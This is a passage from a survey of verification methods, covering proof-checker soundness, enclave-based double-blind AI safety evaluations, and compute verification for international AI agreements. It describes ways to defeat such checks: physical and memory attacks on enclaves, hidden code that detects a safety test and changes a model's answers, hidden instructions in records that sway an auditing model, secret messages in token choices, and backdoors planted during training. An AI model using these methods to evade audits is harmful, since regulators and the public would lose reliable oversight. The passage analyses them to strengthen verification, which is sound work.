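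- They use a stronger theory. Davis and Myreen proved Milawa's logic sound in HOL4, whose logic is stronger. Carneiro's 2019 work showed that an earlier version of Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent after adding certain very large infinite sets. Lean has changed since then, so that proof no longer applies directly.
- They add an assumption. MetaRocq, a project to verify a checker for Rocq in Rocq, assumes that certain computations always finish, which Rocq cannot prove about itself. John Harrison proved HOL Light's logic consistent within HOL Light by adding an axiom. He also did it without the extra axiom, for a weaker logic that lacks infinite sets.
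- They prove only that the implementation follows the rules. This is Lean4Lean's immediate aim, and it leaves open whether the rules are consistent.

The third kind of proof addresses the failures that occur in practice. The overflow that Carneiro found was a programming error, and de Moura says the Collatz bug was too. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron, two checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, do not contradict Gödel. They must either rest on something beyond Lean's own rules or establish something narrower than the truth of every theorem.

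Milawa doesn't break the limit, even though each checker is used to verify a more powerful one. The lower level proves only that the new checker accepts nothing that lacks a basic proof, not that statements with basic proofs are true. The kernel takes that further step when it switches checkers and begins to accept the new proofs as theorems. Davis and Myreen had to justify the switch outside Milawa, in HOL4.

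An AI system that rewrites itself might have no outside system to check the new version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), using an agent that acts only after proving in a formal theory T that the action serves its goals. If the agent considers building a successor that follows the same policy, it can easily show that the successor will act only when T proves that the action is good. To approve the successor, it must also conclude that any action T proves good really is good, even when neither of them has found the proof yet. Löb's theorem blocks this step. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but that successor then needs a still weaker one for its own successor, so each generation can prove less.

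Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide. The problem concerns idealised agents that act on proofs, so it doesn't directly describe current language models. It would matter for designs in which an AI system must prove that its replacement is safe.

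### From application code to a chip design

Milawa and CakeML took experts years of work. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a chain that one person completed in five weeks by directing AI agents. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, used five long-running agents based on Anthropic's Claude models to produce application code, a compiler, a small program that shares the processor between tasks, and a chip design with a RISC-V processor. He submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many people's small designs together. He read no proofs and wrote none of the hardware description.

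Hickey's chain "from application to silicon" combines different kinds of checks rather than forming one unbroken proof. Lean's kernel checked the proofs about how the compiler translates programs' control structures, and the link from the hardware specification to the circuit descriptions generated from it. Three further links compare later versions of the circuit with earlier ones. At least two of these rely on SAT solvers, because in August 2026 no public tool could import general Verilog, a standard language for describing hardware, into Lean. Without certificates, these comparisons depend on the solver being right.

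Most of the chip also did not come from descriptions that Lean checked. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from descriptions that Lean's kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from code that the agents wrote directly. In the revised design, 12.9% of the logic cells came from checked descriptions and 61.9% from the agents' own code. Standard design tools added most of the rest. The cells from checked descriptions are all in arithmetic units and the circuits that pass data to and from them. The agents' own code includes the processor core.

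Hickey reports that his kernel and agents caught errors numbered up to 256 and that no incorrect proof entered the record. He goes too far in considering an incorrect proof impossible because Lean's kernel checked everything. Lean's developers were fixing soundness bugs in that kernel during the project, which ran from 6 July to 11 August. An agent would probably have had to build an exploit deliberately to get an incorrect proof accepted, and Hickey reports no such case. Still, rechecking the proofs with a corrected kernel would be better evidence than his confidence in the old one.

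He also claims that AI has made verification economical. His records do show that it took little of his time, since he was at work for about 37 hours over roughly the last five days while the agents added almost 57,000 lines of Lean. The evidence on relative cost is weaker. He once measured how much verification added to the cost of development, but retracted the figure the same day when another run changed it by a factor of 52.

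Hickey reported these results himself, and the agents that cross-checked the work were part of his project. He made the code public on 16 August and says that one command reruns every theorem, so other people can check the Lean proofs without relying on him or the agents. They can't yet test the chip, which had not been manufactured when Hickey wrote. Tiny Tapeout's estimated delivery date was 12 May 2027.

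## Running an AI safety test inside attested hardware

A proof that a program is correct helps outsiders only if that program is the one that ran. This is hard to establish in AI safety testing, where developers and evaluators each have something to keep secret. Developers rarely hand over a model's weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy once stolen. Evaluators don't want to hand over their test questions, which could end up in training data and inflate later scores. If an evaluator sends the questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer's computers receive them as plain text.

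Contracts and promises not to log the questions reduce the risk, but they don't rule out accidents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models tested. Outsiders, who see neither the model nor the questions, have to take the published score on trust.

One solution is to run the test in an *enclave*, a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The two parties upload their secrets, the model and the questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases only the score. Before uploading anything, they need evidence that the enclave contains the software they agreed on.

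### Recording what a machine loads

A computer's own report that it is safe is no use, because an infected operating system can fake it. *Bootstrapping Trust in Commodity Computers* (Parno, McCune and Perrig, 2010) surveys ways to capture a computer's state securely. A main one is *measured boot*, which uses a security chip to record each piece of software before it runs.

A computer starts in stages. Typically, firmware loads a small program called a boot loader, which loads the operating system, which starts the applications. Measured boot adds a record of each stage:

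1. The security chip sets one of its registers, a small storage cell, to a fixed value such as zero.
2. The first code to run computes a hash of the next stage. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The chip updates the register: new value = hash(old value, measurement).
4. The first code starts the next stage, which measures the stage after it in the same way.

Suppose an attacker has altered the boot loader. The firmware measures the loader before it runs, so the register already reflects the change. The altered loader can send false measurements of later stages, but it can't remove its own, because software can only add to the register. To restore the expected value, the attacker would need a measurement that produces it when hashed with the register's current value. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement for a good hash function.

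The register holds only one short value, so the machine also keeps a log of everything it loaded. The log doesn't need protection, because anyone can repeat the calculation from its entries, and the result won't match the register if someone has changed or deleted one. But nothing measures the first code to run. It is part of the root of trust, along with the chip, and people have to rely on the manufacturer for both.

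### Convincing someone elsewhere

*Attestation* makes this record useful to someone who is not at the machine. The chip signs the record with a private key that is not supposed to leave it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as:

σ = Sign(hash of the code, nonce)

The *nonce* is a random number that the verifier, the person checking the report, chooses for each request. Without it, an infected machine could send a genuine report saved before the infection. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key, then compares the hash with the expected one.

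In the design by Trask and colleagues, outsiders can compute the expected hash themselves by rebuilding the enclave's software from public source, using the reproducible builds described earlier. If someone substitutes different software, one honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch. Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because the same manufacturer already vouches for the signatures, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud company can't alter it for just one of them.

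A valid report may also come from the wrong machine. Parno calls this a *cuckoo attack* in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. Malware on one computer forwards the verifier's request to a genuine chip in another computer, which the attacker has kept clean. AI audit designs counter this by having the enclave create a new key pair when it starts and include the public key in the signed report. The verifier encrypts everything it sends with that key, so only the enclave described in the report can read it. The report still doesn't show which building the enclave is in or who has access to it.

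### Flicker's 250 lines

On an ordinary computer, measured boot produces a record of the firmware, the operating system and everything started since. A verifier who relies on that record must trust millions of lines of code, some of which almost certainly have bugs. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) showed that the trusted software could be far smaller. The system it describes pauses the operating system, runs a short piece of sensitive code in isolation, and then resumes the operating system. A server could use it to check a password without exposing the password to any other software on the machine.

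Flicker relies on a processor instruction that AMD and Intel had recently introduced. On an AMD chip, the instruction disables interrupts and debugging tools and blocks other devices from accessing the protected memory. It also resets a register to zero, has the security chip measure up to 64 KB of code, and starts that code. Software can't reset the register in any other way, and a reboot gives it a different starting value, so a verifier can tell a reset by the instruction from a reboot.

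When the code finishes, Flicker erases its secrets and adds hashes of its inputs and outputs to the register. It then adds a fixed public value to mark the end of the session, so the operating system cannot pass off later results as Flicker's. The signed report therefore covers only the code, its inputs and its outputs.

Flicker adds fewer than 250 lines of code to what an application has to trust, and its one compulsory module has 94. Using the same processor instruction to start Xen, a program that runs virtual machines, would add almost 50,000 lines, plus an operating system. Most applications need more than Flicker's minimum, though. To communicate securely with another computer, a program needs modules for cryptography, memory management and the security chip, which bring the total to about 4,400 lines, still few enough for one person to read.

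An AI evaluation can't be nearly as small, because it needs software to run a model with billions of weights. Current enclaves usually hold a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. The signed record works much like Flicker's, but it covers far more code that could be wrong.

### An audit from upload to signed score

*Attestable Audits*, the 2025 proposal from the University of Cambridge mentioned earlier, involves four parties. A provider has a model, an auditor has test code and questions, a regulator agrees the test with the auditor, and users later want to know whether they are dealing with the audited model. The test has four steps:

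1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a key pair. It publishes a signed report with the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check the report. The provider then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes both. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall score.
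4. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test. It publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

Anyone can then check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. *Attestable Audits* describes the signature as covering the score, but the paper's pseudocode includes only the hashes of the model and the test in the signed statement. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would let an attacker attach a different score to a valid signature.

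A developer could also have one model tested and then sell another. To prevent this, the design also runs the model in an enclave when it answers users. The enclave compares the model's hash with that of the audited model and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score, which a user could later show to a regulator.

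The Cambridge researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (real users' messages to a chatbot, a few of which try to get round its safeguards). They compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to fit it into the enclave's memory.

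| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave roughly doubles the cost of using the ordinary processor. The researchers expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

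Compression also means that the score may not hold for the full model. The enclave can sign a statement that the small model is a compressed copy of the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The design still treats an audit of the copy as a valid approximation. The full model scored 58.9% on MMLU and the compressed one 51.4%, although differences in how much text the models could process also contributed to the gap.

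### From five test questions to a commercial model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU to support this kind of isolation.

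Each side first published a fake version of its data so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real data. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave ran it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Participants spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, and they asked for something simpler to check, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

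*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, for two pilots. One pilot used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The other used prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute that try to elicit content harmful in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

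Either side may also want to keep some of its code secret, such as the code that runs the developer's model or the evaluator's scoring method. The system therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list might include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, but no function that sends data over a network. The other side doesn't need to read the hidden code, but it does have to trust the list and the program that enforces it.

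This is a good use of a small check, but it covers only where data can go. Hidden code that makes no network calls could still detect a safety test and change the model's answers. The evaluator also needs a way to confirm that the hidden code runs the same model that customers use.

The hardware's computing overhead no longer seems to be the main obstacle. The write-ups of both OpenMined trials cite an NVIDIA figure of under 5% for the slowdown from running in a GPU enclave. The US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations involving confidential data and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

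### What a valid signature leaves open

Attestation shows which code was loaded, but not whether the code is correct. If HAL had run its airline benchmark in an enclave, the hardware would still have produced a valid signature for the wrong score. In a talk on their survey, Parno and colleagues listed two questions that come before any check of the machine: whether a function is what the programmer intended, and whether the program computes it. People still have to answer both by reading the code, testing it or proving things about it.

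The code can also change after the chip has measured it. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could alter the running program after the other party has checked the report. They therefore remove logins, keyboards and screens from the enclave's software, and restrict outgoing messages. A bug that lets an outside attacker take over the program would have the same effect as a login, and the signed report would look no different.

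A signed score also doesn't show how many other tests the developer ran. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. An enclave could have signed all 27 results. A public log would help if the rules required developers to record every run, but the hardware can't force a developer to do all of its testing in an enclave.

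### Putting the auditor in the enclave

Some audits involve private records that are hard to check with a fixed program. Suppose a developer has promised not to train on its customers' medical conversations. An auditor would want to search the training data for these conversations, but the developer won't let outsiders read it. In 2026 researchers proposed having a language model read such data inside an enclave. Both sides agree on the model, the question and the form of the answer, and the enclave releases only the answer.

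Other cryptographic methods can compute on private data without requiring trust in a chip, but Duddu and He report that these methods take hundreds of seconds per token for language models. An enclave runs the model at close to normal speed, but isolating the model does not stop its answers from revealing secrets. Duddu and He therefore trained their model to avoid repeating sensitive text and added a monitor that rewords any answer that still reveals secrets. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks.

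An audit can use a stricter and simpler safeguard, a few lines of ordinary code that block every output except "yes" or "no". This limits each run to one bit of information, whatever the model does, and a person can easily check the code. Many runs with different questions could still reveal a lot, so the agreement also has to limit the number of questions.

Checking that the answer is correct is harder. The developer supplies the records and could hide instructions in them that tell the model to answer "no". If both sides agree on a public model so that they can inspect it, the developer can also practise on its own copy until the trick works. Choosing at random among several models makes the trick harder, because the same text has to work on all of them. The auditor also has to check that the developer has supplied all the relevant records. The enclave's signature would be valid even if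 hidden instructions had changed the answer or the developer had left out half of the data.

### When the party under test owns the machine

For Flicker, McCune and colleagues assumed that an attacker could control the operating system and open the computer's case, but could not monitor the connection between the processor and the memory. This assumption was reasonable for protecting a server from malicious software, but it is much harder to justify in an audit, where the machine may belong to the company being tested.

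Enclaves encrypt their memory to protect it from the machine's owner, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this. *Attestable Audits* cites attacks that exploit patterns in the encrypted data (2021), malicious interrupts (2024) and memory aliasing (2025). In the aliasing attack, called BadRAM, a memory module reports a false size, so that two addresses lead to the same location and the attacker can reach protected data through the second. AMD responded with a firmware update.

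In 2025, other research teams placed cheap devices between the processor and the memory, and some recovered keys used to sign attestations on Intel systems. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand an attacker with this kind of physical access. That limit may be acceptable to a bank that rents a cloud server and trusts the cloud company to guard it, but it is a problem for an evaluator if the developer controls physical access to the server.

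A developer that reads the enclave's memory learns the test questions and could later train a model on them. A developer that extracts a signing key can do more harm by signing a report for a test that never ran. The verifier would see a genuine certificate from the manufacturer and a correct nonce. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key only if someone discovers the theft.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees. The physical attacks weaken this argument, because whoever holds the machine may not need the manufacturer's help. This weakness matters for their own pilots, in which Google owned both the model and the cloud. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the tests, and a large company would risk a great deal by doing so. But an outsider who doubts Google has to rely on Google's physical security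 as well as on the hardware. The 2024 trial avoided this conflict of interest by using Microsoft's cloud. The Cambridge prototype had a different conflict, because Amazon supplied both the cloud and the enclave technology.

Auditors could repeat a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. *Attestable Audits* suggests this but notes that a single broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the questions. A neutral host with good physical security may be more practical, but the developer then has to trust that host with its weights.

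Security reviews don't always cover the hardware. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' data privately in the cloud. Its review excluded the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's enclave technology.

The problem is worst between rival governments, which can afford elaborate attacks and may also distrust the factories that make the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider security features in AI chips as one of six ways to verify an agreement. They think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that states can probably get around them until the technology improves a lot. They call for openly published, heavily reviewed chip designs and for ways to check a finished chip against its design. Their other five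 methods don't require trusting the AI chips, and some use separate equipment to check what the chips computed.

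## Re-checking what an AI data centre computed

Rival governments can't rely on attested hardware if neither trusts the other's chips. They could still monitor what enters and leaves a data centre, and re-run a random part of its work on their own computers. Naci Cankaya describes how this might work in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Nobody has built the full system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

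The draft describes a hypothetical agreement under which countries run only approved AI models and ban certain uses, such as fraud. The *operator* owns the data centre and may want to break the rules secretly. The *inspector* wants evidence of what the data centre did, but may also want to steal the operator's model weights. In the worst case, each is a government working with all its companies. Because both want to avoid getting caught, the system can deter cheating without making it impossible. It does so if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

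### From network tap to verdict

An audit has five steps:

1. A *network tap* copies all the traffic entering or leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, including users' prompts and the model's replies.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small batches and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what it contains.
3. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must enter the matching traffic into an *auditing environment*, a few isolated computers inside the data centre.
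4. The operator, the inspector and a third party each have their own computers there. Each set of computers checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the computation and decides whether the agreement allows it.
5. The computers compare their verdicts and release a short result only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result by default lists only the hashes that the inspector asked about.

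The hashes commit the operator to the evidence before it knows which part the inspector will request. An operator who can't produce traffic that matches a hash fails the audit. If a re-run gives a different output, or the computers disagree, the two sides investigate. A disagreement can itself leak information, because the inspector's computer could be programmed to disagree as a way to signal one bit about the secret data. The two sides therefore agree in advance on how many such failures they will tolerate.

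### Glass that both sides can inspect

Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the trace impurities in the silicon, and these changes are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

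In this design, both sides must inspect three kinds of parts, none of which contain digital logic: optical splitters, which copy a light signal into two fibres; data diodes, which let signals pass in only one direction; and enclosures, which stop signals from bypassing the splitters. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so either side can examine it under a microscope.

The splitters let each side check the other's electronics. For example, the operator may fear that the inspector's tap sends out secrets along with the hashes, so a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The tap could also hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light, so the operator's own equipment receives and retransmits the signal. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the operator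 forwarded the hashes unchanged.

Each side also needs its own small trusted computing base. The tap is a fixed circuit, ideally without software. In the auditing environment, a small "instructor" device sends the re-run to a fast, untrusted machine and compares the result with the operator's claim. The instructor doesn't reveal the claim to the fast machine, so the machine can't fake a match by copying it.

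This arrangement removes the need for a chip that everyone trusts, but it depends heavily on physical security. People still have to guard the building, check the cables and make sure nobody has replaced a part.

### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the outputs is false and the inspector re-runs n outputs chosen at random. Each re-run misses the fraud with probability 1 − f, so all n miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false output is therefore:

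1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the outputs are false, 300 re-runs catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Re-runs | Chance of detecting 1% fraud | Chance of detecting 0.1% fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 re-runs work as well for a billion outputs as for a million. But a small fraction of a large total can still be a lot. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer about 17 billion requests a day. If 10,000 re-runs find nothing wrong, the inspector can rule out a fraud rate above 0.03% with 95% confidence, but about five million outputs a day could still be false. That may be good enough for detecting large-scale cheating, but it may not catch a single conversation that could help someone build a weapon.

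The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict the sample. An operator who knows which outputs the inspector will choose can compute those honestly and cheat on the rest. Another assumption is that a re-run always exposes a false output. If re-runs expose only half of the false outputs, the chance of detecting fraud in 1% of outputs with 300 re-runs falls to 78%.

The sample misses any traffic that bypasses the taps, such as data an operator might send out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya proposes jamming and filtering these channels until their capacity falls below the kilobit-per-second range, since blocking them completely is much harder. One kilobit is about 125 characters of text, so this limit would do more to stop someone from smuggling out a large model's weights than to stop short answers.

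The inspector can also look for hidden work by filling a machine's memory with random data and asking for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. If the memory is secretly being used for something else, the machine has to fetch the data from elsewhere, which takes one or two microseconds instead of about 0.1. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that this timing test can tell one server's memory from another's.

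None of this helps with a data centre the inspector doesn't know about, so Baker and colleagues propose accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips. Deciding what counts as large-scale is difficult because advances in distributed training may let developers combine many small clusters for one large run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

### Getting the same answer twice

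Because of floating-point rounding, an AI chip can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. The order may change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles at once. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in software that turns text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed the numbers by about 10⁻⁷ in a 32-bit format and 10⁻⁴ in a 16-bit one. With an 8-bit method that scales numbers according to the whole batch, the changes reached 0.03. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one token and, as a result, all the text after it.

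*DiFR* (2025) allows for this noise by treating the re-run as a statistical test. The inspector processes the same prompt and reply with the declared model, settings and random seed, then checks whether ordinary rounding could explain the differences. If it can't, the operator may have used another model, a more heavily compressed version or different settings. An operator can still hide things within the tolerance, for example by encoding a secret message in choices between almost equally likely tokens.

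Exact re-runs would remove this hiding place. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common inference software gives identical results if the inspector knows enough about the original run and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies unpredictably. The inspector needs the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the operator has to log just one extra number per step.

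Cankaya also reproduced the results of several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit in software, without using identical hardware. Rounding errors can then serve as evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them. The demonstration used a small model, Qwen3 4B, and the emulator was not built for speed. How much it would slow down an audit of a large model is still unknown.

Even an exact method doesn't show who is to blame for a mismatch. A mismatch can occur because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, but a cheating operator can also falsely claim that this happened. The two sides would have to test the system for false alarms and agree on a way to investigate mismatches that leads to a clear finding.

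### Replaying a training run

Training is much harder to re-run. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so replaying a whole run exactly would take about as much computing as the original, and one early rounding difference could change everything after it. Training is also harder to monitor, because its chips exchange far more data than chips that answer requests. The taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or sample very fast internal links.

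An inspector can instead replay only parts of the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this method, and Cankaya suggests that developers record hashes of every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and of the training data used between checkpoints. The inspector can then load one checkpoint, repeat the steps to the next and compare the results. Differences can't build up over the whole run, because each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint. But a developer may need to tamper with only a few steps, for example to plant a back door. If the run has 10,000 segments between checkpoints and the developer tampers with one, replaying 300 segments chosen at random has a 3% chance of finding it.

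Another option is to check the finished model instead of its training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computing this takes doesn't depend on the length of training. The timing tests used synthetic numbers in networks with the dimensions of real models. Such a certificate can't show what data the developer used or how much computing the training took, and an agreement might limit either.

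A developer could also prove every training step cryptographically, but proving a step takes far longer than replaying it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

### Testing a matrix product with a random vector

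Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying *matrices*, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. To test whether AB = C, pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For example, take:

A = [[1,2],[3,4]], B = [[2,0],[1,2]] and the false claim C = [[4,4],[10,9]]

The last entry of C should be 8. With r = (1,1):

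- Br = (2,3), so A(Br) = (8,18).
- Cr = (8,19), which exposes the error.

With r = (1,0), both sides equal (4,10) and the check misses the error, because the 0 cancels the column that contains it.

If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the check misses a false product at most half the time. This is because a false product has at least one entry where AB and C differ. Once every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry, at most one of the two choices for the remaining entry can make the two sides agree. Twenty independent checks therefore miss a false product less than one time in a million. Choosing the entries of r from a larger range makes a single check much more reliable.

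The check is fast because it never multiplies two matrices together. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the standard method of computing AB takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one check takes about 50 million. Whoever supplies C must not know r in advance, or they could choose an error that r misses. The arithmetic must also be exact, since rounding could make a correct product fail the check.

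A client can use the same idea to check a rented server's work. For a weight matrix W, the client computes rW once for a secret r. When the server claims that Wx = y, the client compares (rW)x with ry, without needing W again. *Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the client keeps "challenge projections" of the weights to check the server's products. For Meta's Llama 4, which has about 400 GB of weights, the client stores only 3.3 GB, and the server does no extra work. However, the result convinces only the person who holds the secrets, not the public.

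### What a proof of inference costs

Anyone can check a *succinct proof* without having the model's weights. The operator first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Many of these systems check matrix products with the *sumcheck protocol*, which also uses random numbers to expose errors. Each round halves the number of terms in a sum, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The operator derives the random numbers from a hash of its earlier messages in the proof, so people can check the finished proof later without contacting the operator. For steps that are hard to express as sums, the operator proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

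The prover has to account for every intermediate number, which makes proofs slow to produce. Speeds have improved a lot since 2024, though the systems below differ in what they prove and how secure they are:

| System | Model tested | Reported speed on one GPU | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
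| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Attestable's figures come from the company's own blog, and the company has not published the code.

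FlashProve, from Anthropic and outside collaborators, hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and that checking a proof takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. The speed in the table is easy to misread because it counts the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, and it comes partly from handling 24 requests at once. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports that each FlashProve proof confirms only one new token by default. *Maverick* reports 58.8 seconds for proving a single token after a 1,024-token prompt.

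Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including any random choices between tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But Sable doesn't hide the weights completely, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on exam questions and school mathematics. An operator would have to serve the whole-number version, because proving exactly how a GPU rounds is still an open problem.

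FlashProve also shows how much checking a small verifier still needs. Its developers wrote one verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only what the system's soundness theorem covers. They also wrote a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two gave the same result on every test proof, but nobody has proved the C++ version correct. People also have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the published design.

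Random sampling makes these overheads more manageable. At an overhead of 94 times, proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the GPU time. Cankaya calculates that even the much slower zkLLM, running on 100 GPUs, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all of them passed, the inspector could rule out a fraud rate above 0.028%.

### When a check needs outside judgement

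These proofs all concern a fixed calculation, but some audits depend on outside answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. Theorists call any such source an *oracle*. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether a checker can verify a claim that depends on an oracle while learning nothing except that the claim is true, a property called *zero knowledge*. They proved that no method works for every such claim, even if the checker may take much longer than the original computation.

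Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every test in a laboratory. The proof uses a huge table of random test results, with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test. In one case, the company's molecule passes every test. In the other, no molecule does, but a cheating company picks one at random, pretends that it passed and sends the same messages as the honest company. The checker must accept the honest company and reject the cheating one. The two cases differ only in that molecule's row, so the checker has to look up a test in that row, which requires knowing the molecule. Any method that catches the cheating company therefore reveals the honest company's secret.

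The same limit applies to *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Either debater can reveal the secret if both know it, but if only one does, the other debater and the judge together are in the same position as the single checker.

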